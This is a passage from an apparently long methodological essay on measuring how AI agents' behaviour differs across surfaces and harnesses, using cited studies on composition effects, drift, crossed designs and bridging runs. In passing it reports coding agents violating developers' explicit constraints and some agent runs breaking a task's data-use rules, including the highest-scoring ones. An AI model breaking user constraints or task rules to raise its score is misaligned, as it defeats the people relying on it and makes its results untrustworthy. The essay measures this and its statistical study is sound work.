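| GPT-5.3-Codex | Command line (Codex) | 17.2% | 6.8% | +10.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | API | 6.8% | 2.0% | +4.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | API | 3.9% | 0.0% | +3.9 |
| gpt-oss-20B | Self-hosted API | 23.6% | 65.9% | −42.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Self-hosted API | 23.7% | 32.4% | −8.7 |
| Qwen 3 8B | Self-hosted API | 6.2% | 7.1% | −0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Self-hosted API | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |

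All the closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, declined more when the criticism was visible. The open-weight models either declined less when it was visible or showed no clear difference. Zhang, Chu and Krishnan conclude that the direction of the effect is more closely associated with whether a model's weights are open or closed than with the surface.

The part of that conclusion about the surface is well supported. Claude Opus 4.7 shows the pattern through both the command line and an API, and closed models still differ from open ones when all are reached through an API. The command line is evidently not needed to produce the pattern.

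But the surface may still have a large effect on the size of the gap. Claude's gap was 26.2 points wider in Claude Code than through the API, about six standard errors if the responses are independent. Claude Code raised the decline rate for visible criticism by 10.8 points and lowered it for hidden criticism by 15.4. These changes nearly cancelled out in the average across the two conditions, which was about 36% in Claude Code and 38% through the API, so a tester who looked only at that average would have concluded that the surface hardly mattered.

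The samples may also have differed. The command-line figures come from 300 responses per condition and the API figures from 1,000. In another of the study's experiments, Claude's decline rate ranged from 43% to 98% depending on which forum the prompt named. If the two samples contained different mixes of forums, part of the 26-point difference would come from the posts rather than the models.

The command line also produced a false signal. When the researchers ran more than four Claude Code processes at once, Anthropic's rate limits blocked many requests, and their parser recorded the resulting errors as decisions not to respond. In two Moltbook communities, the error rate reached 82%. It fell below 2% after the researchers reran the requests one or two at a time. If they had missed this, Claude Code would have appeared to make Claude far more reluctant to reply.

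The other half of the conclusion, about open weights, is much weaker because every open-weight model in the comparison was small. These models had between 7 and 20 billion parameters, whereas the paper's estimate for Claude is well over 200 billion. The comparison included no large open-weight model and no closed model known to be small, so it can't separate the effect of open weights from the effect of size. None of the four open-weight entries ran in a command-line harness either. Differences in size, training or hosting could explain the split just as well as open weights could.

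The prompts suggest another possible explanation. The main text describes visible criticism as public to other commenters, but the prompts instead varied whether the agent could read the criticism. The visible version quoted it and added that the agent could choose not to respond. The hidden version stated that someone had replied, withheld the reply and asked the agent to respond to whatever it might have said. A model that follows instructions closely would decline more often with the visible version, even if its behavior did not depend on who could see the exchange. Larger models usually follow instructions better, so this alone could explain the difference between the large closed models and the small open ones.

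### What the earlier paper measured

The earlier work, *Do Agents Repair When Challenged — or Just Reply?* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), compared Moltbook with Reddit. After a critical reply, the original author returned to the discussion in 40.9% of cases on Reddit and 1.2% on Moltbook. To find out whether the models or the forum's design was responsible, the researchers gave one Claude model the same 50 scenarios with the criticism visible and with it hidden. Phrases such as "fair point" or "I meant" appeared in about half of the responses when the criticism was visible and in 6% to 8% when it was hidden.

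This experiment measured the wording of replies, while the later study measured how often agents declined to reply. The earlier paper also considered a different surface. It suggested that Moltbook's design may prevent agents from seeing criticism of their posts, and did not compare a command line with an API. The later results therefore do not overturn the earlier ones. A model can decline more often when it sees criticism and still concede more when it does reply.

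A later version of the earlier paper makes the open-weight explanation look less general. It repeated the experiment with four models from the table above: GPT-5.4, which is closed, and the open-weight gpt-oss-20B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. All four used more conciliatory wording when they could see the criticism, by 32 to 34 points for GPT-5.4 and by 7 to 42 points for the open-weight models.

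### One gap, two explanations

Zhang, Chu and Krishnan also give two very different estimates of what a change of version can do. They write in their introduction that a silent change of Claude version raised the decline rate by 25 points on r/buildapc, a Reddit forum about building computers. The figure comes from two sets of runs in Claude Code. Opus 4.6, reached through the alias "opus", declined 32% of the time, and a pinned Opus 4.7 declined 7%. The researchers compared two versions that were both available in May 2026, and did not observe the alias switching between them.

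An appendix divides the same 25 points quite differently:

| Source | Points | Responses out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | about 2.5 | 1 |
| Claude Code's system prompt | about 10 | 4 |
| Rest of the harness | about 12.5 | 5 |

The last column follows from the sample size. With 40 runs per cell, one response changes the decline rate by 2.5 percentage points, so the estimated snapshot effect is a difference of one response. At decline rates around 20%, the difference between two such cells has a standard error of about 9 points. The data are therefore compatible with no snapshot effect and with one several times larger than 2.5 points. The paper calls the breakdown approximate.

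The appendix also seems to conflict with the main text, which says that both versions ran with the same harness and system prompt. If they did, neither the harness nor the prompt could by itself create a gap between the versions. Opus 4.7 declined about as often through the bare API (8%) as in Claude Code (7%), so the harness had little effect on how often that model declined.

An interaction between version and harness would reconcile the figures. Suppose Claude Code makes Opus 4.6 decline much more often but leaves Opus 4.7 almost unchanged. The two versions would then differ by only a few points through the bare API but by 25 in Claude Code. Someone who changed the version first would credit most of the gap to the harness, while someone who changed the harness first would credit nearly all of it to the version. Both would have measured correctly, but neither could state the version effect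 without naming the surface.

The gap also depended on the forum. On the two Moltbook communities for which the paper gives details, Opus 4.6 and 4.7 declined at similar rates, although with 40 runs per cell, a 10-point difference could easily go undetected.

The study's comparison of OpenAI's models uses far larger samples and only the bare API, but its results are no more consistent. When the prompt simply asked how the author would respond, GPT-5.5 declined 40.5% of the time and GPT-5.4 12.6%, a difference of 27.9 points. In the experiment on visible criticism, the rates were 6.8% and 3.9%, a difference of 2.9 points. The two experiments used different prompts and may have used somewhat different posts. The version effect was about ten times as large in the first experiment as in the second, so an investigator who had run only one of them would have reported a very different effect from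 one who had run only the other.

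## What does filtering to the shared models fix?

Filtering to the shared models removes the composition effect, but it does not remove drift and cannot separate an interface effect from an architecture effect.

To apply the filter, keep only the models that have measurements on both surfaces. Subtract each model's rate on surface A from its own rate on surface B, then average the differences, giving every model equal weight. If S is the shared subset and |S| is the number of models in it, the estimate is

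(1/|S|) × Σ [*Y*(*m*, B) − *Y*(*m*, A)],

where the sum runs over the models *m* in S.

In the earlier four-model example, surface B added 6 points to every model's violation rate, yet the average fell by 6. Filtering to the shared models keeps M2 (−2 points) and M3 (+6 points), which average to an estimated effect of +2 points.

| Models kept | Estimated effect of moving to B | What the estimate contains |
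|---|---|---|
| All four | −6 | Surface, drift and composition |
| M2 and M3 | +2 | Surface and drift |
| M3 | +6 | Surface |

The filter gets the sign right but not the size. To reach the true +6, the investigator must also drop M2, whose alias moved to a new snapshot between the two dates. That leaves one model, and the investigator would know to do that only if a changelog or a drift test had revealed the switch.

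Filtering to the shared models removes the composition effect because both averages now include the same models, so losing M1 and gaining M4 no longer affects the comparison. Drift remains because M2's snapshot changed, and comparing a model with itself cancels only what stayed the same.

Even the +6 is the combined effect of everything that differs between the two surfaces. If A is a bare API and B is a command-line agent, the harness might have added 9 points and the interface removed 3, or each might have added 3. The harness and interface changed together for every model, so choosing which models to compare can't separate their effects.

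### When the subtraction works

Filtering to the shared models isolates the surface effect only if each model runs as the same snapshot on both surfaces, on nearby dates, and with the same tasks, settings and grader.

The same model name can refer to different snapshots, as M2 shows, and the provider of a chat product may not disclose which snapshot it uses. Any hidden difference between the snapshots will look like a surface effect.

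Dates matter even when the model snapshot is fixed, because the harness and serving stack can still change. Claude Code's harness, for example, changed several times within seven weeks.

Averaging over the shared models does not remove differences in tasks or grading. If surface B has harder tasks, every model's difference between surfaces includes the extra difficulty, and adding more models makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

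### A leaderboard gap that changes sign

*AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides enough data to try the filter on real models. It tests whether an agent acts in character when the task does not mention the relevant trait. For example, an agent playing a vegan should not order meat. The tasks run on four surfaces: a questionnaire, a chat, a website and a desktop application. The leaderboard covers 20 configurations, each a model with fixed settings. Four accept only text, so they have no desktop score.

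For the 16 configurations scored on both surfaces, the average score for staying in character is 72.8% on the website and 71.0% on the desktop, a drop of 1.8 points. Including the four configurations that have only website scores lowers the website average to 69.9%, which makes agents look slightly better at staying in character on the desktop.

Three checks help to interpret such a change:

- Report both estimates. Here they are +1.0 and −1.8, so the composition effect is 2.8 points.
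- Compare the dropped models with the survivors on the surface where both ran. The four text-only configurations averaged 58.6% on the website, 14 points below the others. Their absence had raised the desktop average.
- Drop one model at a time. The filtered estimate stays between −2.3 and −1.3, so no single configuration determines its sign.

The last check can be too reassuring when several models come from the same company. The six OpenAI configurations scored an average of 4.8 points lower on the desktop than on the website, while the other ten showed no average difference. The leaderboard therefore suggests a desktop disadvantage only for OpenAI's models. The models may not be the cause, because the desktop tests used different interface software for different vendors. The website and desktop tasks also differ, and filtering to the shared models doesn't correct for that.

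Huang and colleagues used stricter filters for their comparisons. To compare all four surfaces, they kept the six OpenAI configurations and 140 scenarios that all six had completed on every surface. To compare vendors, they used eighteen configurations on chat and the website, where all vendors shared the same interface software and judge model. One of the two configurations not included, GLM-5.3, had a different judge.

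The eighteen-configuration comparison shows how models differ on a common set of tasks, but it cannot measure the gap between chat and website because it has 383 chat tasks and 703 website tasks. The choice of surfaces also affected the ranking. Gemini 3.8 Flash ranked first and GPT-6 Astra fourth on the full leaderboard, but on the shared chat and website tasks, Astra ranked first and Gemini third.

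### When the survivors are unusual

The comparison of six OpenAI configurations shows what a filter can miss when the surface effect varies by model. The table gives the questionnaire pass rate minus the pass rate on each other surface, in percentage points:

| Model | Minus chat | Minus website | Minus desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | −0.7 | −4.3 | +5.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | +5.7 | +3.6 | +18.6 |
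| GPT-6 Luna | +12.9 | +7.9 | +24.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +7.1 | +10.0 | +20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +7.1 | +10.0 | +17.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +15.7 | +13.6 | +21.4 |
| **Average** | **+8.0** | **+6.8** | **+17.9** |

If OpenAI had retired every model except Astra before anyone tested the chat surface, the filtered gap between questionnaire and chat would have been −0.7 points instead of +8.0. That estimate would be correct for Astra but badly misleading about the other models. The difference between models is unlikely to be noise, since the 95% interval is −6.4 to 5.9 for Astra and 7.5 to 25.5 for GPT-5.6 Luna.

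In this experiment, weaker models generally lost more in chat. Since providers mostly retire older models, which tend to be weaker, a filtered comparison could show a shrinking gap over time even if each model's gap stayed the same.

Filtering to fewer models also makes the estimate less precise. In the four-model example, with 100 independent tasks per cell, the filtered difference of +2 points has a standard error of 3.6 points, compared with 3.0 for the misleading unfiltered difference of −6. Running the same tasks on both surfaces and comparing the results task by task can recover some of the lost precision.

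Task-by-task comparisons, though, need a baseline for how much results vary when the surface stays the same. When Huang and colleagues repeated the tests on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two runs on the same surface gave different outcomes for between 8% and 26% of tasks. Astra passed almost the same number of scenarios on the questionnaire and in chat, but 27 of the 140 (19%) had different outcomes. That is within the range for the other two models, and could therefore occur without any surface effect.

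Even among the shared models, the surfaces differ in several ways at once. In the chat version, a scripted partner pressed the agent to act out of character, and a language model judged many of the conversations. The questionnaire applied no such pressure, and code scored most of its answers. The 8-point average gap therefore doesn't separate the effect of the pressure from that of the chat format.

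### Vanishing products in price indexes

Economists face the same problem when they measure inflation. A matched-model price index tracks the price of each product, or "model", and averages the changes. A product that is no longer sold contributes no price change.

Pakes (2003), in *A Reconsideration of Hedonic Price Indexes with an Application to PC's*, explains why this biases the index upwards. Products tend to disappear when better ones make them obsolete and their market value is falling, so the prices of the surviving products fall less than those of products overall. A hedonic index can include products that have disappeared, because it uses a product's features to estimate what it would have cost in the later period. Among personal computers, about 85% of products disappeared each year. Matched-model indexes for 1995 to 1999 showed almost no change in price, while a hedonic index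 fell by 15% to 19% a year. *An Experimental Component Index for the CPI*, a later paper on US consumer prices, describes the hedonic method as a partial correction.

In a comparison of agents, the counterpart would be a surface effect that differs between retired and surviving models. Nobody can confirm this difference directly if the retired models never ran on the new surface. Comparing the two groups on the old surface gives only indirect evidence, because groups with equal violation rates there could still respond differently to a new harness.

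New products can distort a matched index as well. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) compared price indexes for AI models sold through APIs between January 2025 and July 2026. The matched-model index fell by about 7% a year, and the main quality-adjusted index by about 40% (95% interval 10% to 59%). The list prices of existing models barely moved. Most of the improvement came from new models that offered more capability at a similar price, and a matched index misses the change that occurs when a new model enters the market. The size of the gap is uncertain because Zhu estimated capability from benchmarks, some of which may have leaked into training data. Different benchmarks and statistical corrections gave annual falls of 29% to 59%.

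The matched index is still a good measure of how the prices of existing models changed, just as a filtered comparison is a good measure of how behaviour changed for the shared models, but neither describes the whole market. How often agents on surface B break constraints is a question about the product, so the answer should include the composition effect and weight each model by how much people use it.

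### Models missing from one side

A model may have results on just one surface because it was retired or because it failed to run on the other. The interface may have caused that failure.

*Natural Language Tools* (Johnson, Pain and West, 2025) compared two ways for a model to choose tools. In the standard approach, the model writes a structured call in JSON, a strict data format. In the alternative, it lists every available tool and writes "yes" or "no" beside each. Ten models used both, and average accuracy rose 18.4 points, from 69.1% with structured calls to 87.5% with plain language. The researchers ran DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's two open-weight GPT-OSS models only on the plain-language version, citing the models' limited ability to call tools at the time.

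The 18.4-point gain is calculated from the same models on both sides, so it doesn't reflect differences in which models were included. But if a model is left out because it cannot produce structured calls, the comparison loses one of the cases where the interface matters most.

In a replication, *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools*, Somma, Plante and Premji (2026) found that two of the three excluded models, both GPT-OSS, do support structured calls. They concluded that the original test program was probably incompatible with these two models. Plain language raised accuracy by 3.4 points for the smaller GPT-OSS model and 24.0 for DeepSeek-R1, but lowered it by 6.4 for the larger GPT-OSS model. The average gain across the three models was 7.0 points, well below the original 18.4, so excluding them may have exaggerated the benefit of plain language.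 The stated reason for the exclusion would suggest instead that it understated the benefit.

The studies disagree even more about some of the models that both ran on both sides:

| Model | Gain from plain language, original study | Gain in the replication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +6.2 | +1.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +16.3 | +20.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +12.2 | −33.7 |
| Kimi K2 | more than +50 | −0.6 |

Keeping only the models common to both studies would still leave other differences between them. The replication used new test software, reached some models through other hosts and had incomplete data for Gemini. A model that scored very low in only one study could also have had an incompatibility like the one suspected for GPT-OSS, but neither paper establishes the cause.

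The average gain in the replication depends on how the results are combined. The headline gain of 14.9 points pools all test conditions, including some that a model completed with only one of the two methods. Calculating the difference between the two methods for each model and weighting all fourteen models equally gives 12.5. Dropping Claude Sonnet 4, which had the largest gain, lowers this to 10.1, while dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro raises it to 16.1. The average remains positive, but it poorly predicts the gain for any particular model.

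Trials can be missing as well as models. Qwen3-VL produced errors in 307 of its 320 structured trials. Its accuracy on the few remaining trials was 60.7%, well above the 33.8% it achieved with plain language. Somma and colleagues counted its structured accuracy as zero because the 60.7% covered only the trials without errors.

They applied this correction only when at least 70 of the 80 trials in a condition had failed, so a condition with 69 errors would have kept its misleading score. Counting every error caused by the interface as a failure would be more consistent. Trials interrupted by network outages should be rerun instead, because outages are not evidence about either interface. Another problem is that the Qwen comparison sets one plain-language condition against four structured ones.

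### Keeping only the tasks that agents solved

Filtering tasks by success creates a similar bias. In *A Decade in a Day*, Wu, Tao and Guo (2026) studied how agents operate desktop software through code. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash on 255 tasks in six applications, using four releases of each application. For each model, they changed only the software release and kept the harness, tasks and automated checks fixed. Both models had a higher success rate on the newest release than on the oldest in all six applications.

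The success rates cover every task, but the counts of operations and exploratory turns cover only tasks that a model solved in all four releases. Wu and colleagues restricted the counts because a failed run can stop at any point, so its length is hard to compare with that of a complete solution. The restriction is sensible for comparing finished work, but it also excludes tasks that a model failed in one release and solved in a later one, which are the tasks where the interface helped most.

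In the mapping program QGIS, DeepSeek's success rate rose from 41% in the oldest release to 69% in the newest, but the average number of operations on the tasks it solved in every release went up by 4%. Someone who looked only at that count would have concluded that the new interface was no better.

In one of the study's examples, an agent in QGIS 3.10 used 662,000 input tokens trying to map countries by GDP and still failed. In version 3.44, the same agent finished the map with 36,000. If its other attempts in the old version also failed, the filter would remove this task from the count.

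A better filter uses a criterion that the agents' performance cannot affect. When building the benchmark, Wu and colleagues dropped a proposed task only if a reference procedure, separate from the tested agents, could not produce the required result in one of the releases.

The same risk arises in safety tests. If an investigator compares constraint violations only on tasks that agents completed on both surfaces, the comparison excludes cases where an agent correctly stopped on one surface because finishing would break a rule.

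### When the records do not name the model

Logs of real use often lack the information needed to filter by model. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 coding sessions, some in integrated development environments (IDEs, graphical programs for writing code) and some on the command line. It used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to or corrected something the agent did. Violations of the developer's explicit constraints made up 49.5% of the command-line episodes and 32.3% of the IDE episodes.

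All the IDE sessions came from SpecStory, while the command-line sessions came from SpecStory and a second collection, SWE-chat. To check whether this difference had produced the gap, Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison within SpecStory. The command-line share of constraint violations fell to 44.8%, narrowing the gap from 17.2 points to 12.5. Faulty code was still more common among the IDE episodes, but that gap also narrowed, from 14.4 points to 11.2.

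The check is good evidence that the second collection alone did not create these differences. It does not hold the model fixed, because SpecStory does not record which model answered. The agents and the work developers gave them also differed. Developers tend to work closely with an agent in an IDE and delegate larger jobs on the command line, so part of the remaining gap may come from their choice of task.

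The dates also differed, with the command-line sessions concentrated towards the end of the study. Constraint violations became a larger share of episodes over time on both surfaces, so some of the 12.5-point gap could be due to that change. Comparing sessions from the same months would have reduced this problem but left fewer sessions.

The comparison also depends on whether violations are counted per problem or per message. Constraint violations made up 49.5% of the problems developers raised on the command line and 32.3% of those they raised in IDEs. But developers raised only 0.051 problems per message on the command line, compared with 0.132 in IDEs. That works out to roughly 2.5 constraint violations per 100 messages on the command line and 4.3 in IDEs, which reverses the comparison. However, developers often assign a larger job in each command-line message, so the lower rate per message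 does not show that command-line agents follow constraints better.

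## Which new runs separate the effects?

Running every combination of interface and architecture on one fixed snapshot separates their effects. Repeating an old configuration alongside a new one shows how much of a difference comes from the passage of time. Both need more runs than most comparisons include. An investigator can combine four designs:

| Design | What to run | What it identifies | What it assumes |
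|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed | Every level of one factor with every level of another | The effect of each factor and their interaction | Every combination can be built, and the snapshot is the same in all of them |
| Simultaneous or interleaved | All conditions at once, or in mixed order over the same hours | The difference between conditions, free of changes over time | The conditions don't disturb one another |
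| Bridging | The old configuration again, on the same date as the new one | The effect of the new configuration, separate from the effect of time | The old configuration still exists in full |
| Anchor | An open-weight model with stored weights, on both dates | Drift in a hosted model | Everything else that changed affected both models equally |

### Crossing interface and architecture

In the earlier four-model example, the pinned model M3 broke constraints in 10% of tasks on surface A and 16% on surface B. Filtering to the shared models could not divide that rise between the interface and the architecture. Two hybrid cells can, one with only the new interface and one with only the new architecture. Suppose they give these rates:

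| | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| **Old architecture** | 10% | 11% |
| **New architecture** | 13% | 16% |

The new interface adds 1 point under the old architecture and 3 under the new one, so its main effect (the average of the two) is 2 points. The new architecture adds 3 points with the old interface and 5 with the new one, a main effect of 4. The interaction is

(16 − 13) − (11 − 10) = 2 points.

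If the investigator ran only one hybrid, the answer would depend on which one. With the new-interface hybrid, they would attribute 1 point to the interface and 5 to the architecture, while with the new-architecture hybrid they would attribute 3 points to each.

The interaction is harder to measure than the main effects because its standard error is twice as large. A main effect averages two differences, so with *n* independent runs per cell and a rate near *p* in each, its standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The interaction subtracts one difference from the other without averaging, so its standard error is 2√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

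At rates near 12%, a standard error of 1 point for the interaction requires

*n* = 4 × 0.12 × 0.88 / 0.01² ≈ 4,200 runs per cell,

or almost 17,000 in total. About 1,060 runs per cell would give the main effects the same precision. Even with 4,200, a true interaction of 2 points would be statistically significant only about half the time, and an 80% chance of detecting it takes about 8,300 runs per cell. Using the same tasks in all four cells and comparing the results task by task lowers these numbers if some tasks reliably provoke violations and others don't.

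The hybrids also have to exist. Hou and colleagues built one by generating a command-line version of each MCP tool. An outsider can't do the same with a chat product, because its interface and hidden harness are only available together.

### Crossing the model with the prompt or harness

The same design works for models and harnesses. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had language models review papers submitted to a machine learning conference, and counted how many papers each model rated on the "accept" side. Two versions of Claude Opus reviewed the same 24 papers in Claude Code under four sets of instructions, with a few reviews excluded:

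| Instructions | Opus 4.6 accepts | Opus 5.5 accepts | Gap on papers both reviewed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main prompt | 82% | 12% | 68 |
| Without a sentence warning against inflated scores | 95% | 21% | 74 |
| With a stated acceptance rate of 30% | 92% | 12% | 79 |
| Claude Code's system prompt replaced by one line | 57% | 12% | 43 |

The version gap is large in every row, so neither the review prompt nor Claude Code's system prompt created it. But replacing the system prompt narrowed the gap by 25 points, because Opus 4.6 became stricter while all 24 of Opus 5.5's ratings stayed the same. Noise probably doesn't explain this change, since 25 points is about five papers and repeating the main condition moved only one paper across the threshold for each version. Part of the interaction was unavoidable, though, because Opus 5.5 had accepted only three papers, so its rate could not have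 fallen by 25 points.

Guo also varied the model version separately at two stages of the reviewing process, writing critiques and rating them. Each version rated critiques from both versions, with the original scores removed. When the rater saw only the critique, Opus 5.5's acceptance rate was 17 points higher than Opus 4.6's. When the rater also saw the paper, it was 14 points lower. Whether the harness supplied the paper therefore changed which version was the harsher rater.

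The MedicalHarness experiment by Wang and colleagues is a much larger crossed design, with 8,025 runs across five models and five harnesses. It is balanced, with the same number of runs for every model-harness pairing, so the variation due to models, harnesses, interaction and repetition adds up to the total without overlap. The researchers served all the models themselves, each from a fixed set of weights, so no provider could update a model unannounced.

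On average across four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variation in scores, the harness for 12%, their interaction for 12% and run-to-run variation for 18%. These shares differed widely between tasks. When agents had to find facts in long patient histories, the harness and interaction together accounted for 40%. In the multi-step data workflows, where agents rarely succeeded, run-to-run variation accounted for 40%, slightly more than the model's 36%. The best harness had a statistically clear lead over the second best in only 2 of the 20 combinations of model and task type.

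Each harness ran largely as shipped, so tool formats, prompts and stopping rules all changed together. To measure the effects of individual components, Wang and colleagues built a harness with three mechanisms they could switch off separately. On browser tasks, removing the planning tool lowered GPT-OSS-120B's success rate by 18 points but left Qwen3.6-35B's average unchanged. Removing the summaries of old messages lowered the two models' success rates by 17 and 39 points, respectively.

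The summaries mattered this much partly because the researchers had limited the model's input to make summarisation necessary. In the ordinary harnesses, with full-size inputs, summarisation happened in only 2% to 5% of runs. Removing a mechanism can have an effect only in runs where it would have operated. The experiment also removed only one mechanism at a time, so it can't show whether planning matters more when the summaries are missing.

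### How much identical runs differ

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) measured run-to-run variation by repeating one job. A coding agent had to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and the researchers scored each resulting program on a million unseen flights. The score is the chance that the program ranks a delayed flight above a punctual one. Three agents ran on two models, 52 times per pairing, with the same settings throughout.

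The average scores of the six pairings differed by at most 0.0095, which is less than the standard deviation across a typical pairing's own runs (0.0107). If someone had compared two agents on the same model using three runs of each, the weaker pairing would have scored higher 28% to 44% of the time.

To detect a given gap between two conditions with 80% probability, the researchers use the approximation

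runs per condition = 16 × (standard deviation)² / (gap)².

For the largest observed gaps between agents on the same model, this formula gives 39 runs per agent on one model and 113 on another. Estimating an interaction involves four noisy averages instead of two, so the factor of 16 becomes 32.

Their data show a possible interaction between model and agent. Moving from GLM-5.3 Flash to the larger GLM-5.3 raised the average score by 0.0152 in the agent pi and by 0.0055 in OpenCode. These gains differ by 0.0097, or 3.3 standard errors, with roughly 50 usable runs for each combination of model and agent. But the researchers noticed the pattern only after seeing the results, and it was no longer clear when they scored the same programs on flights from the following year.

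The two models also ran on consecutive days, so a change at the hosting service could have contributed to the gains. An earlier batch, in which the two models' runs overlapped in time, showed a similar average gain, but it had only eight or nine runs per model.

Rule violations were harder to compare than low scores because they were much rarer. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules on data use, including the seven highest-scoring runs. Each pairing had 52 runs, and the number of violations per pairing ranged from zero to five. Even between those two extremes, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.06. Although 52 runs per pairing is a lot for this field, it was too few to show that one pairing broke the rules more often than another.

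### Running the conditions together

A fixed snapshot can perform differently at different times. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave gpt-4o-2024-08-06 the same physics problem ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. The average score showed no long-term trend, but daily and weekly rhythms accounted for about 20% of its variation and together produced a swing of about 14 points on a 100-point scale.

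The researchers suspect that providers save computing power at busy times, but they could not check this from outside. The study covers one problem and one model. Because it picked out the strongest rhythms and measured their size in the same data, 14 points is probably too high. Even a swing half that size could hide or imitate the 6-point surface effect in the M3 example. *GardenBench* (2026), which tests many models daily, found that their ranking changed from day to day in the second half of August 2026, although some of that movement is presumably ordinary run-to-run noise.

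Interleaving the runs protects against such changes. For M3, the investigator would run each task in all four cells, in random order and within a few minutes, before moving on to the next. A slow change at the provider would then affect all four cells about equally. With two surfaces, the strictest version is to submit each prompt to both at almost the same moment, as Wang, Baumann and colleagues did in their chatbot audit.

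Running conditions at the same time can also cause errors that are mistaken for behaviour. In the forum study, parallel runs of Claude Code hit rate limits, and the resulting errors looked like decisions not to reply. An investigator should therefore compare error rates between conditions before comparing behaviour.

### A bridging study: Regent Chess

A bridging run repeats the old configuration on the new date. The total change then splits into two parts:

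new configuration now − old configuration then = (new configuration now − old configuration now) + (old configuration now − old configuration then).

The first bracket is the effect of the configuration and the second is the effect of time. Joshi (2026) used this design in *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs* to recheck a finding about Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

The test was Regent Chess, a variant in which one piece on each side secretly holds royal status. Capturing that piece wins the game, and its owner can secretly transfer the status to another piece. On each turn the model chose a move and gave probabilities for which enemy piece was royal. The game software tracked the royal piece, so these probabilities could be scored. For each piece the model named, the error was (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the piece was royal and 0 if not. Joshi then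 subtracted the error that would result from spreading the probability evenly over all enemy pieces, so a positive score means the model did worse than it would have with an even spread.

In the original study it did much worse, and only 1 of its 62 high-confidence beliefs about a capture was correct. The follow-up gave these results:

| Model | Configuration | Games | Score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
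| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, original study | Old | 60 | +0.0696 (0.0428 to 0.0937) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, repeat | Old | 100 | +0.0530 (0.0329 to 0.0714) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, same day as the repeat | Rebuilt | 100 | +0.0101 (−0.0036 to 0.0234) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, separate period | Rebuilt | 150 | +0.0242 (0.0108 to 0.0363) |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, interleaved with the row above | Rebuilt | 150 | −0.0131 (−0.0155 to −0.0108) |

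The old finding recurred under the old configuration. Rebuilding the configuration on the same day, under the same model name, improved the score by lowering it 0.0429 (0.0182 to 0.0667), which removed most of the deficit. The result reversed with the next model tested, Gemini 3.7 Flash, which did better than the uninformed guess. The reversal also appeared with a higher output limit and in smaller tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra.

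For Gemini 3.1, the score fell by 0.0595 between the original study and the rebuilt configuration. The bridge divides this change into −0.0429 for the configuration and −0.0166 for time. The interval for time runs from −0.0483 to +0.0157, so the data are compatible with either no drift or a substantial amount. Running more new games could not settle the question, because the original 60 games alone keep the interval at least 0.0254 wide on each side of the estimate. Anyone who expects to need a bridge later should therefore collect a large baseline while the old system is still running.

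The bridge doesn't show which part of the configuration mattered. Six components changed together:

- the route to the model, through an OpenAI-compatible endpoint or the provider's own API
- whether one call asked for both the move and the probabilities, or two calls asked separately
- how the prompt presented the model's own hidden royal piece
- the reasoning setting, which was absent in the old configuration and medium in the rebuilt one
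- whether the harness passed on sampling settings
- the edition of the rules document, although the two editions differed only in their version notes

The list mixes interface, architecture and settings. These runs don't show which component is responsible, though the reasoning setting is an obvious candidate. Testing every combination of the six components would take 64 cells. A fractional design, which runs a chosen subset of those combinations, can estimate the six main effects from eight cells if the components don't interact.

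Other features of the study make the sizes of the effects less certain than their signs. The old and rebuilt configurations ran one after the other on the same day, not interleaved. Only 72% of the model's probability statements were usable in the repeat, compared with 82% in the original, and Joshi left the rest out of the score. Gemini 3.7 also named about twice as many pieces per turn as Gemini 3.1, which affects the average error. The second run of the rebuilt configuration gave +0.0242, and measured against it the effect of rebuilding would have been 0.0288 instead of 0.0429, although the two runs are close enough that the difference could be due to chance.

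The model comparison is also incomplete because Gemini 3.7 never ran under the old configuration, where it might have shown the deficit too. The product tier changed along with the version, from the cheaper Flash-Lite for Gemini 3.1 to Flash for Gemini 3.7.

### An open-weight model as an anchor

A bridge needs the old model or configuration to remain available, which a provider can prevent. An investigator who stores the weights of an open model can run it on any later date. If *m* is the hosted model and *o* the stored one, the estimated drift in *m* between dates *t*₁ and *t*₂ is

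[*Y*(*m*, *t*₂) − *Y*(*m*, *t*₁)] − [*Y*(*o*, *t*₂) − *Y*(*o*, *t*₁)].

The stored model hasn't changed, so any change in its results must come from the harness, the tasks, the grader or chance. Subtracting that change from the change in the hosted model's results leaves the hosted model's drift, including changes in how the provider serves it. This is the same difference-in-differences calculation that compared Claude Code with the bare API.

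In the four-model example, M3 played this role, and the estimated drift in M2 was −8 points. With 100 independent tasks per cell, the standard error of that estimate is about 7 points. The calculation has the same form as an interaction and needs as many runs.

The formula assumes that the other changes affect both models equally. Guo's results show that this assumption can fail badly. Suppose Claude Code's system prompt had been replaced by the one-line version between two dates, with Opus 5.5 as the anchor. The anchor's score would have stayed the same, and the formula would have given a 25-point drift for Opus 4.6, even though that model had not changed. Using several anchors of different strengths is safer. If all their scores change by the same amount, the assumption is more plausible. If the changes differ, the investigator knows not to trust the subtraction.

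The anchor's measured behavior also has to have room to change. In the forum study, Llama 3.1 8B declined to reply in 0% of cases whether or not it could see the criticism. It would be a poor anchor for a change that makes agents reply more readily, because its rate of declining could not fall any further.

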